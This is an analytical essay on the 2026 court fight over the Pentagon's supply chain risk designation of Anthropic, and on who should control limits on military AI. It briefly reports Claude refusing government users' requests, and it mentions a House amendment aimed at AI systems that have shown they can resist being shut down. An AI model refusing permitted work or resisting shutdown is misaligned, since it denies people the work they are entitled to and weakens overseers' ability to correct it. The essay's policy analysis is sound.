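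The Pentagon had also skipped several safeguards. Its regulations require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, assessed it instead. He said that a reorganisation had given his office responsibility for AI risks. In six letters to congressional committees, Hegseth asserted that nothing less drastic would work, but he did not say what the Pentagon had considered. Lin thought the Pentagon had an obvious alternative, because it could use its ordinary purchasing powers to stop using Claude, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it do so.

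Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk grew when Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Lin thought officials who truly feared sabotage would not have kept negotiating in March. In April the White House was discussing collaboration on Mythos, a new Anthropic model, and the National Security Agency was reportedly deploying it.

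Her ruling gives vendors limited protection. The Pentagon can still refuse a product because of its usage policy. Her findings about access also depended on how Anthropic delivered Claude Gov. A vendor that runs the safety software around its model, as OpenAI says it does, could not show in its defense that it has no control after delivery. It could still argue that openly agreed control is neither covert nor hostile.

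### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that Claude presented a risk under the 2018 Act. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. They relied on restrictions that Anthropic had trained into Claude, on occasions when Claude had refused government users' requests, and on the dispute over Claude's use in the overseas operation. They wrote that this dispute had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work as needed.

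The majority gave the key words their ordinary meanings. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade association that opposes the ruling, to "manipulate" meant to skilfully arrange, operate or control something, and to "deny" meant to decline to grant or allow it. Under these definitions, Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it and denies Claude's functions by making it refuse certain tasks. Katsas said he had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but the definition depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

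The majority could accept that Anthropic had no remote access and still find a risk, because the company trains each new version. At the hearing in May, Katsas said it hardly mattered whether the judges considered the current model or the one the Pentagon would need in three months, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Lin had also considered future versions, but thought the Pentagon needed some reason to expect secret sabotage. Katsas thought the restrictions Anthropic openly intended to keep were reason enough to find a risk.

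This difference also affected how the judges viewed milder measures. The majority accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" rather than examine how each major contractor used Claude. The concern is practical because Claude could remain inside a contractor's product after the Pentagon stopped buying from Anthropic. Lin had rejected the same argument about subcontractors, partly because it did not appear in Michael's memorandum and partly because ordinary procurement rules can also exclude subcontractors.

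Anthropic also argued that the Pentagon should have let it respond before excluding it. The majority held that any mistake was harmless, because the company received the supporting documents on 19 March, answered them and lost its request for reconsideration on 3 June. Anthropic complained that the government should have told it about that decision sooner, according to Miller (2026), in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*.

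Supporters of the ruling stress that a vendor's control creates uncertainty for the military. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, Thayer (2026) criticised the California decision on those grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He agreed that judges should be able to review national security claims and that companies may criticise the government or decline its business. But he objected to a vendor supplying an essential system while reserving control over lawful uses of it.

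The uncertainty is real, but the record contains little evidence that Anthropic's limits had hurt military operations. The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention involved the commercial model at a civilian agency, and no one showed that Anthropic had interrupted the overseas operation. The majority still deferred considerably to the Pentagon's judgement because it concerned national security, and did not require the Pentagon to wait until a model failed in combat.

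### Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen Henderson thought the majority had defined "manipulate" too broadly. The word comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions. Courts often read a general word at the end of a list in light of the specific words before it. Henderson therefore read the law as covering only deliberately subversive acts that a supplier carries out by deception.

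At the hearing, she had seen no evidence that Anthropic acted maliciously and had called the Pentagon's decision "a spectacular overreach". In her dissent, she argued that Congress did not write this law for a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes. She did not claim that the company's limits were harmless to the Pentagon.

She also worried that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation. If a willingness to enforce a contract is enough for that designation, she wrote, a contractor poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulating its product. The law still requires the secretary to find that an exclusion is necessary, so not every restrictive contract would lead to one. But a vendor that bargains openly would depend mainly on the secretary's judgement for protection, and courts review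 that judgement with deference.

Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, agrees with Henderson that Congress had other threats in mind, and faults the majority for relying on a dictionary. The majority's best answer is that Congress chose the words "any person" in 2018, eight years after writing "an adversary" into the earlier law. That choice shows that the supplier need not be an enemy, but it does not settle whether an open restriction counts as manipulation, because "any person" describes only who may create the risk.

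### Did the Pentagon punish a refusal or a speech?

The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of section 3252. The courts could therefore reach different results on the two designations without either misreading its statute. But the judges disagreed about why the government acted, which matters for the First Amendment under both statutes.

Each court cited what the Pentagon had previously tolerated to support its answer. Katsas noted that the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract in 2025 even though the company had advocated AI safety since its founding, and that negotiations continued after Amodei published a long essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons. The Pentagon acted only after Anthropic rejected a contract term, as Reason's extract from the opinion shows. Lin observed that the Pentagon had praised Claude during the two years the two restrictions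 were in place, and that officials first mentioned a supply chain risk after the dispute reached the press.

Neither history settles the matter, because in early 2026 the Pentagon began to insist on the clause and the disagreement became a public fight. Anthropic's refusal is enough to explain why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, but it explains much less well why Hegseth tried to bar military contractors from doing any business with the company. That order could not have made Claude more reliable in a military system, and the language of his announcement suggests that he also wanted to make an example of Anthropic.

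Both motives were probably present. Katsas thought heated language was seldom a sound basis for judging whether a government action was lawful, and noted that Hegseth's post also described the contractual demand. His point is fair, but Lin was reviewing the order against contractors as well as the designation, so she had more reason to ask what the punishment was for. Henderson did not address the question because she had concluded that the statute did not authorise the exclusion.

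### Appeals and the removal of Claude

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to reconsider the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, Law360 reported in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. Anthropic had lost before the panel even though fifteen outside briefs backed it and one backed the government.

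On 20 November the full court had yet to decide. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings favourable to the executive in three major cases since 2018. Full-court rehearings are rare, so three examples support the prediction only modestly.

In the California case, the government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. It is unclear whether the government has separately appealed her August judgment. Legal observers expect the two cases to last for years.

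The surviving designation keeps Anthropic out of the Pentagon's supply chain. When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it in April, the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of judges managing military technology during a war. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that contractors could not use Claude on defence contracts. Lin's injunction left other agencies free to use Claude.

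The removal was less orderly than the 180-day deadline implied. AP reported in April that the administration had let government staff and contractors keep using Claude after Lin's injunction. The deadline passed at the beginning of September, before the D.C. Circuit had ruled. There is no clear public evidence that the Pentagon had removed every copy by then or has done so since.

### Is an open limit a kind of sabotage?

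Suppose a company sells the Pentagon a surveillance drone whose software turns it back after 80 kilometres, and states this limit in the contract. The drone could physically fly further, so the limit may lead to deaths if a unit later needs to search 90 kilometres away. But the Pentagon can plan around the limit, ask for another version or buy a different drone.

Now suppose that the company hides the same limit. It may have a good reason, such as keeping drones from straying across a border and starting a war. The United States had a similar reason for secretly altering the HIMARS launchers it gave Ukraine, although these American procurement laws did not protect Ukraine as a buyer. A crew that does not know about the limit cannot prepare an alternative, and may discover the limit only when the drone turns back. The buyer also loses the chance to decide whether the product is acceptable.

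In a third case, the company sells an unrestricted drone, then declines to supply next year's model. The Pentagon loses a future capability but can still use the drone it bought, although that drone may become useless if a rival's air defences improve.

No judge decided these cases, but the reasoning in the two rulings and the dissent gives a fair idea of where each would lead.

| | California court on section 3252 | D.C. Circuit majority on section 4713 | Henderson on section 4713 |
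|---|---|---|---|
| Declared range limit | Not a risk, because nothing is covert | Possibly a risk, because the seller arranges the software to withhold a function | Not a risk, because the seller is open about it |
| Hidden range limit | Probably a risk, if the seller counts as an adversary | A risk, whatever the motive | Probably a risk, because the seller deceives the buyer |
| No next version | Not a risk by itself | Unclear, because the seller denies a future product but does not alter the current one | Not a risk by itself |

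The California court and Henderson separate the first two cases by asking whether the buyer knew about the limit. This test fits the ordinary meaning of sabotage and gives vendors a reason to disclose their limits. But a disclosed limit can cause the same failure as a hidden one. Telling a procurement office about a limit may not help a soldier who uses Claude inside another company's product and has never seen Anthropic's terms.

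The majority asks instead whether the vendor can withhold a function the Pentagon needs. This test has the advantage of focusing on the danger to the mission, which even a well-meaning supplier can create. But it is very broad. Every product lacks some functions its maker decided to leave out, so a strict reading could treat an ordinary design choice as manipulation. The majority could reply that leaving out a function differs from blocking one the product already has. Under that distinction, giving a drone a small fuel tank would not count as manipulation, but software that turns the drone back while it still has enough fuel to continue would.

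The third case is awkward for the majority because Katsas relied on the Pentagon's need for future models. If refusing to supply a future model were a supply chain risk, the Pentagon could respond only by excluding a company that had already stopped selling. A law that compels production would be a more direct remedy, which may be why Hegseth considered the Defense Production Act. A company that stops selling can leave the military without a good replacement, but it has not made any military system behave unexpectedly.

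Claude's restrictions fall somewhere between a declared limit and an undeclared one. Anthropic openly stated its two prohibitions, but a soldier could still meet an unexpected refusal without anyone having concealed anything. That possibility is the best argument for treating AI differently from the drone, whose limit the Pentagon can measure quickly.

Even a model from a vendor that accepts every lawful use can refuse requests unexpectedly. Such a vendor may be less likely to train in restrictions the Pentagon dislikes, which is a reason to prefer it when awarding a contract. But the Pentagon would still have to test each new version of the model.

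## The argument that vendors should keep control

The two courts decided what the Pentagon may do to a supplier that restricts its product. Neither had to decide whether a vendor ought to restrict a military's use of AI in the first place. The case for doing so depends on four premises, though its supporters seldom set them all out together:

1. The vendor knows how its model fails better than the buyer does.
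2. Existing law leaves some serious uses unregulated.
3. Vendor control would prevent those uses.
4. Nobody else is better placed to hold that control.

Supporters also differ in how much power they want vendors to have. Some want vendors only to be free to refuse a sale. Others want them to sell models with limits declared in advance, and still others want them to be able to intervene after delivery, which is much harder to justify.

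### Who knows how the model fails?

Anthropic objects to fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no person involved, because it says AI is not yet reliable enough for them. Dario Amodei said in the company's statement of 26 February 2026 that such weapons may one day be critical to national defence, and that the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer to help make the systems more reliable.

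A vendor knows things about its model that a buyer cannot easily discover. Its engineers remember which faults they tried and failed to fix, and its commercial customers run into failures that no test would have included. Amodei's warning is also more believable because it put a contract at risk, though it may have hurt Anthropic less than it seems. In *Anthropic and the Pentagon*, published on Schneier on Security, security technologist Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders call the company's stance "primarily posturing" and argue that a reputation for morality is valuable when rival models perform about equally well.

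A military knows things that a vendor doesn't, such as how an enemy disguises its vehicles, how a sensor behaves in smoke and how tired operators use a screen. A model that does well in the vendor's tests may do badly inside a missile launcher, and a mediocre model may be safe enough if the system around it catches its errors. The Pentagon already tests each new version of Claude, and it has orders to do more. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI, and called for a plan that includes a national security test range. But Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for its operational testing office by two-thirds.

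The vendor therefore probably knows the model better than the military does, though the military knows more about the mission. That is a good reason for the vendor to share what it knows. A company that makes truck brakes and finds they fail in heavy rain should warn the army, but it does not need to be able to control the trucks remotely. The vendor's knowledge supports keeping control only if the military is likely to ignore the warning. A commander in a hurry might ignore it, but then the argument depends on doubts about the military's judgement.

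The argument from reliability also has limits. It does not apply to mass surveillance, where Amodei fears that the model would do the job well, and it may stop applying to autonomous weapons if they improve. In *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance*, published on Dorf on Law, the constitutional lawyer Michael Dorf imagines a future in which autonomous weapons kill fewer civilians than human soldiers do. He asks whether using them might then be a moral duty, but says he has no strong view.

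### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, an internal policy issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The Department of Defense says commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. According to the summary in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI rules, the Pentagon must test these weapons, and people must be able to intervene if one starts to behave in unintended ways. Senior officials review certain weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them.

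The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office worked on the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, such as those that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles while a person supervises. The deputy secretary can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need. In 2019 a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the review. Breaking Defense inferred that either no proposed weapon had been lethal and autonomous enough to need it, or the Pentagon had granted waivers. Congress has since legislated on these waivers in a provision titled "Notification of waivers" (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*).

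The directive fits language models poorly. It regulates weapon systems, but a model might only recommend targets to an officer, who then has a few seconds to agree. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system, which would require a new definition. The directive also contains no specific testing procedures for AI, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) thinks updating the definitions would be enough, but notes that people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means.

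The directive's greatest weakness as a restraint is that the Pentagon can rewrite it. Trump's June memorandum ordered an update within 90 days, by early September, and a review every year after that. As far as is publicly known, the Pentagon has not issued the update. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring wrote in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) that the update could radically change how the United States approaches warfare with AI.

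### Data the government can buy

Many phone apps record where their users go, and data brokers buy and resell these records. In 2018 the US Supreme Court ruled, in *Carpenter v. United States*, that the police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not think this ruling applied to data it bought from brokers.

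In Anthropic's statement, Amodei starts his case for a ban on domestic mass surveillance by saying that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. He adds that intelligence agencies have acknowledged that this raises privacy concerns.

AI reduces the amount of work involved. Suppose an analyst needs an hour to turn one person's purchased records into a profile of their friends, habits and beliefs. Profiling a million people would take a million hours, or about 500 analysts working for a year. No agency would assign that many analysts to people it had no reason to suspect. A model could do the same work in days, so the shortage of analysts would no longer protect anyone. Dorf makes the same point about the surveillance Edward Snowden exposed in 2013, in which the government collected far more than its staff could read.

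Amodei thinks some of this surveillance is still legal. Dorf thinks mass surveillance is already unlawful and that autonomous weapons, under current conditions, would probably violate international law. If he is right, a contract for "any lawful use" already excludes both, and Anthropic's two prohibitions look unnecessary. Dorf thinks Anthropic wanted them because it didn't trust the Pentagon to interpret the law correctly, and that it was right not to.

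Congress needs to pass a new law if Amodei is right, but if Dorf is right, the main need is for someone outside the Pentagon to check how the Pentagon interprets existing laws. Either way, the phrase "any lawful use" gives weak protection. The evidence of a gap in the law is stronger for purchased data than for autonomous weapons, because the laws of war apply to those weapons as they do to any other.

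### Would someone else supply the model?

A vendor's refusal prevents a use only if the military cannot get a good enough model elsewhere. OpenAI took Anthropic's place within hours. Schneier and Sanders add that the Pentagon had already deployed dozens of open-weight models, which it could keep using even if every big technology company refused to sell. They also note that users preferred the best company's model to a lower-ranked one only about six times in ten. That figure measures users' preferences, so it may understate differences on hard military tasks.

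Refusals quickly lose their effect. Suppose each vendor independently has an 80% chance of refusing a certain use.

| Capable vendors | Chance that all refuse |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 4 | 41% |
| 8 | 17% |

Real vendors do not decide independently. Employees and customers may push several companies towards the same limit, and a large contract may tempt them all to drop it. Google and OpenAI both say they share Anthropic's two red lines, according to Axios, so the three companies could conceivably hold to them together. But Google reportedly agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. Trump's memorandum also tells agencies to speed up buying from multiple vendors, which makes it easier to replace any company that refuses.

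Vendors could try to agree on common limits, but competitors who jointly decide what not to sell may break antitrust law. In September, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported an attempt to change that law for AI. It is unclear whether the exemption would have covered an agreement about military customers.

Anthropic's refusal may have had more effect through politics. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) links the dispute to new limits in the Senate's defence bill. Liang attributes the Senate's interest more broadly to unease about the administration's changes to military AI policy. A company that publicly explains why it refuses a sale can alert legislators to a problem, even if a rival quickly makes the sale instead.

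### Can a control channel survive a war?

A vendor that keeps a connection to a delivered model has to decide what happens if the connection breaks. If the model keeps working, a buyer can escape the vendor's control by unplugging a cable. If the model stops, an enemy can disable it by jamming the signal. Better engineering can make a break less likely, but the vendor still has to make this choice.

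An enemy could also take over the channel. Nvidia has warned of the same danger with kill switches in chips. Trump's memorandum addresses this danger and the vendor's own power together, directing agencies to ensure that "no commercial entity or adversary" can prevent the use of a military AI system, disable or degrade it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

These dangers are much greater for weapons than for surveillance. An agency sorting phone records in a data centre has a good connection and can usually wait an hour for a disputed request, while a drone under fire lacks a good connection and cannot wait. But substitutes are easiest to find for surveillance, since sorting and matching records does not require the best model available. Vendor control is therefore safest where the buyer least needs that vendor, and the premise that it would prevent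 the worst uses is weak in both cases.

### What Congress has done so far

A law would answer the objection about rivals, because it would bind the Pentagon whichever model it used, including one it had downloaded. Schneier and Sanders conclude from the dispute that a public that finds military uses of AI unacceptable should pass laws against them rather than rely on companies to resist the government.

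Congress has passed some modest measures. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 includes a framework for assessing and overseeing AI models, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The stricter proposals are in the bill for fiscal year 2027.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's version, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), would write the directive's review process into law. Liang explains that autonomous weapons would have to let operators supervise and stop them, switch to manual control in a failure, and keep records of how they selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses. The bill would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. But it largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technology.

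The bill's limits on surveillance are harder to judge. Bloomberg Law reports that it would ban the use of AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. Liang finds it less specific on domestic surveillance than rival bills from Democratic senators. A literal ban on tracking any individual would stop ordinary counterintelligence, so the bill's effect would depend on its definitions and exceptions.

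Several of those rival bills came out within a week of each other in June. The committee used substantial parts of Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. It left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from choosing nuclear targets as well as from launching the weapons.

According to Liang, the House version requires the Pentagon to update its own policy and gives it more discretion over the content. The House version may go further than the current directive in one respect. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the House committee wanted to extend the limits on autonomous weapons to software for mission planning and target selection, which CSIS thinks the current definition misses. In June, the House also received an amendment aimed partly at AI systems that have shown they can resist being shut down (U.S. House of Representatives,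 2026).

These bills contain less about what vendors may put in a contract. According to a summary from the Senate Armed Services Committee, its bill would make contractors justify restrictions on technical data. That would help mechanics who lack repair information, as F-35 mechanics do, but it seems to have little to do with an AI company's usage policy.

The House passed its bill on 22 July, MeriTalk reported. As of mid-October, the Senate's version had passed only in committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include robust limits. No final text was public in early December, and the bill will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends in January.

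Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in early October, and two months later an internal Pentagon memo set deadlines for establishing it, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

Even a finished law could be vague. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has lacked a clear definition for years. Axios reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation, a technology policy lobbying group, wants a "five-second rule" to give operators time to think before approving an attack. Five seconds is very little time to check a target, but an inspector could measure it.

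### Who else could hold the control?

A government that licenses the export of an AI model can attach conditions to the sale, as it does for missiles. It has diplomatic leverage that a vendor lacks, and foreign buyers are used to negotiating with it. But American end-use monitoring has done a poor job of establishing how buyers use weapons, and it would probably do worse with software. Export conditions also wouldn't constrain the vendor's own government, which would be setting them for itself.

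Joint custody means that two parties must agree before a system can be used. From the late 1950s Britain hosted American Thor nuclear missiles on these terms. A British officer and an American officer each had a key, so neither country could use an armed missile alone. By contrast, the United States alone controls the codes for the locks on American bombs in Europe.

An AI vendor and a military could use cryptography to share control of a model, although no military is publicly known to have tried it with a language model. One method hides a secret number in a straight line. Suppose the secret is 7, and a line starts at height 7 and rises by 3 at each step. The vendor gets the height after one step (10), the military gets the height after two (13), and a third party, such as a court, gets the height after three (16). Any two of them can work out the slope and follow the line back to 7. One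 of them alone learns nothing about the secret, because a line through a single point could start at any height. Real systems use very large numbers and slightly different arithmetic.

The third party makes the arrangement fairer and more dependable. If each keyholder is reachable 99% of the time, a system that needs both of two keyholders is available 98% of the time, while one that needs any two of three is available 99.97% of the time. These figures assume that the keyholders do not become unreachable together, which could happen in a war. Joint custody therefore suits slow decisions, such as loosening a filter or installing a new version, but would work very badly for approving individual strikes.

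Under Trump's memorandum, a vendor already may not change a military system without the government's approval, which is half of such an arrangement. The Pentagon would probably reject the other half, which would let the vendor block the government's changes. It might find three keyholders easier to accept, since it could overrule the vendor if the third party agreed. The scheme would still depend on a hardware lock that the military could not break, and current locks may not be strong enough.

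Independent inspectors with security clearances could check for misuse without a lock. They might work for Congress and read records that vendors cannot see, including the risk scores that the Pentagon's copy of Claude produces. Suppose an inspector reads 1,000 random prompts out of a million. If ten of the million are forbidden, the inspector has about a 1% chance of seeing one. If a surveillance programme accounts for 10,000 of the million, the inspector will almost certainly see several. Random inspection would therefore be a reasonable check on mass surveillance but a poor one on a single unlawful strike. To investigate a strike, the inspector would need the weapon's own records.

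Some groups want checks before the military uses a model. Axios reports that Hamza Chaudhry of the non-profit Future of Life Institute is pushing for more openness about the Pentagon's dealings with AI companies and for better testing before deployment. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to verify AI systems before the Pentagon awards a contract. The group welcomed the Senate bill for requiring model verification and privacy assessments, according to Rocco's *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*.

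The administration prefers to make commanders and agency heads responsible for lawful use. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, contrast this with oversight by outside regulators. A chain of command can correct a subordinate's mistake quickly, but it is badly suited to catching an abuse that its own leaders ordered. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), dismisses the memorandum's promises on civil liberties as "lip service".

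| Holder of the control | Main advantage | Main weakness | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress, through legislation | Binds the Pentagon whichever model it uses | Slow, and hard to enforce in secret programmes | Stricter rules pending |
| Exporting government | Diplomatic leverage over foreign buyers | Cannot restrain itself | Established for arms |
| Joint custody | Neither side can change the limits alone | Needs a lock that a state cannot break | Not known to exist for AI models |
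| Cleared inspectors | Can see classified use | Can report misuse but not stop it | Partial proposals |

Each of these would be a better permanent holder of this control than a company for at least some uses, so the claim that no better holder exists is false in principle. The claim is closer to the truth in 2026, when the directive is awaiting a rewrite, the bills are unfinished and no outside inspector has a clear mandate. That supports at most a temporary role for vendors, which should shrink as these institutions improve.

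### How much each conclusion needs

| What the vendor claims | It knows the failures better | Law leaves gaps | Its control would work | No better holder exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It may refuse to sell | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| It may sell with declared limits | Needed for limits based on reliability | Needed, or the limits add little | Not needed | Not needed |
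| It should keep the power to intervene | Needed for limits based on reliability | Needed | Needed | Needed |

The freedom to refuse a sale does not depend on any of the four premises. A company can decline because it does not want to take part, even if it is sure a rival will. Schneier and Sanders defend this freedom along with the Pentagon's freedom to buy elsewhere. Even the America First Policy Institute, a critic of Anthropic's position, accepts that a company can refuse. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act challenged that freedom.

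Anthropic defends selling with declared limits. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon is entitled to choose its contractors, and that his company had never objected to a particular operation or tried to limit its technology "in an ad hoc manner". That is hard to reconcile with Emil Michael's account of the December 2025 meeting, where he says Anthropic offered to consider exceptions in real time. Four trade associations backed Anthropic in court on narrower grounds. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) treats the dispute as a disagreement over commercial contract terms, which the Pentagon should not have turned into a national security finding. The associations were defending every supplier's ability to negotiate, whatever they thought of Anthropic's two prohibitions.

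A vendor's declared limits are useful mainly where the law has a gap or where it is unclear how the Pentagon will interpret it, because a limit that repeats a clear law adds little. The limits only have to keep the vendor's own product out of the forbidden use, not prevent that use everywhere. The buyer knows the terms and can choose another supplier.

OpenAI comes closest to claiming a power to intervene after delivery, since it says it keeps full discretion over the safety software around its models. Alex Turner of Google DeepMind seems to want something similar, judging by his complaint about Google's agreement. This position depends on the argument's two weakest premises, that vendor control would be effective and that no one else is better suited to hold it. The position is most defensible for surveillance that runs on the vendor's own servers, as long as Congress has not acted, and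 least defensible for a weapon in combat.

Keeping technical control also conflicts with current American policy. Trump's memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with exceptions of up to a year. Nguyen and Horowitz read this as a rule against companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology. The memorandum may still allow contractual limits, because it forbids a capability to prevent use, which a promise in a contract doesn't give the vendor. But a classifier that OpenAI runs and that can block prompts plainly gives OpenAI that capability. OpenAI could argue that the Pentagon approved the arrangement by signing the contract, but it is unclear whether the memorandum's exception for government approval covers blocking a use or only modifying the system.

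## The sovereignty objection, at home and abroad

American officials appeal to democratic control to defend their ban on vendors keeping the power to disable military AI. Foreign buyers of American weapons make a similar-sounding complaint about the United States. Both are called sovereignty objections, but they are different arguments.

At home, the objection is that an elected government, not a company, should decide how the country uses force. Abroad, the objection is that a state is not fully independent if a foreign company or government can disable its weapons. The remedies also differ, because a government can bind its own companies by law but has little power over another country's.

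### Who decides how a democracy fights?

When President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, he wrote that the decision about how the military fights "belongs to YOUR COMMANDER-IN-CHIEF". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the armed forces, and said that "unelected tech executives" would not determine their future. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reproduced both posts. The argument behind them has four premises:

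1. People who answer to voters should decide how the armed forces use force.
2. A vendor that limits what the military may do with its product makes part of that decision.
3. The vendor does not answer to voters.
4. The law already contains the limits that the public has chosen.

If all four are true, the military should buy only from vendors that accept every lawful use.

Hardly anyone disputes the first or third premise. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that the Pentagon makes military decisions. The appeals court that ruled against his company wrote that in a republic "it is the President and the Secretary of War" who must balance the risks, as The Next Web's *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) reported.

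Palmer Luckey, the founder of the American weapons maker Anduril, gives the best defence of the second premise. He argues that even a simple limit requires difficult judgements. If a contract allows autonomous weapons only for defence, someone has to decide what counts as autonomous and what counts as defence. He gives the example of an aircraft carrier parked off the coast of a country that considers the United States the aggressor. Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, an essay by the technology analyst Ben Thompson, quotes him at length. In Fortune (2026), Luckey warned of a "corporatocracy" in which executives control foreign policy.

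Luckey is right that whoever interprets a limit has some power over operations. But under Anthropic's contract, the Pentagon would have interpreted the limits first, and the company could only have objected afterwards.

His argument applies better to OpenAI, which says it runs the safety software around its models. Tillipman (2026), a specialist in government procurement law, argues that this control could constrain the military more than the written restrictions Anthropic wanted. Yet the Pentagon reached its agreement with OpenAI within hours of breaking with Anthropic. Either it did not expect OpenAI to use that control, or it objected less to vendors' power than to a vendor openly refusing its terms.

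The fourth premise is the weakest. Thompson asks what standard there could be other than laws passed by an elected Congress. Thayer's *In Claude We Trust?* (2026) also argues that surveillance concerns belong in Congress rather than in a contract dispute. But Hegseth imposed the "any lawful use" clause by memorandum; Congress did not write it. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) points out that the Pentagon's contract terms can become de facto rules for the whole industry. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026) calls this "regulation by contract" and considers it profoundly inadequate.

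Both sides were therefore making public policy that no legislature had voted on. Hegseth still had the better democratic claim, because he answers to an elected president and Amodei doesn't. But his claim would be stronger if Congress had considered AI surveillance and decided to permit it.

Opinion polls complicate the appeal to voters. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host, cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support AI companies restricting military use as to say the military should use the tools however it wants. Only 28% of people who voted for Trump in the last two elections favoured the Pentagon's demands, according to The Argument. These figures show that the limits were popular, but they don't give a company a mandate, since the same voters might prefer that Congress set the limits.

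### Refusing to sell is not giving orders

Many of Anthropic's defenders accept most of the Pentagon's principle but deny that it justifies what the Pentagon did. Wildeford, in *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic*, agrees that arms makers do not choose the military's targets or missions. He adds that if every contractor could veto particular uses, company boards would shape military doctrine through a patchwork of private rules. But he concludes that the Pentagon should simply have ended the contract. Former national security officials argued similarly, in a court brief quoted by the Society for the Rule of Law, that the government may prefer a different product but may not punish Anthropic for its beliefs.

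If the government can buy elsewhere, it keeps the decision about how to fight. It loses only the use of one company's product.

Anthropic's defenders also point out that sellers often attach conditions. Nextgov, a news site on government technology, notes that contractors routinely restrict how the government uses their products. The Pentagon needs intellectual property rights from contractors before it can modify or upgrade their AI systems, according to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026).

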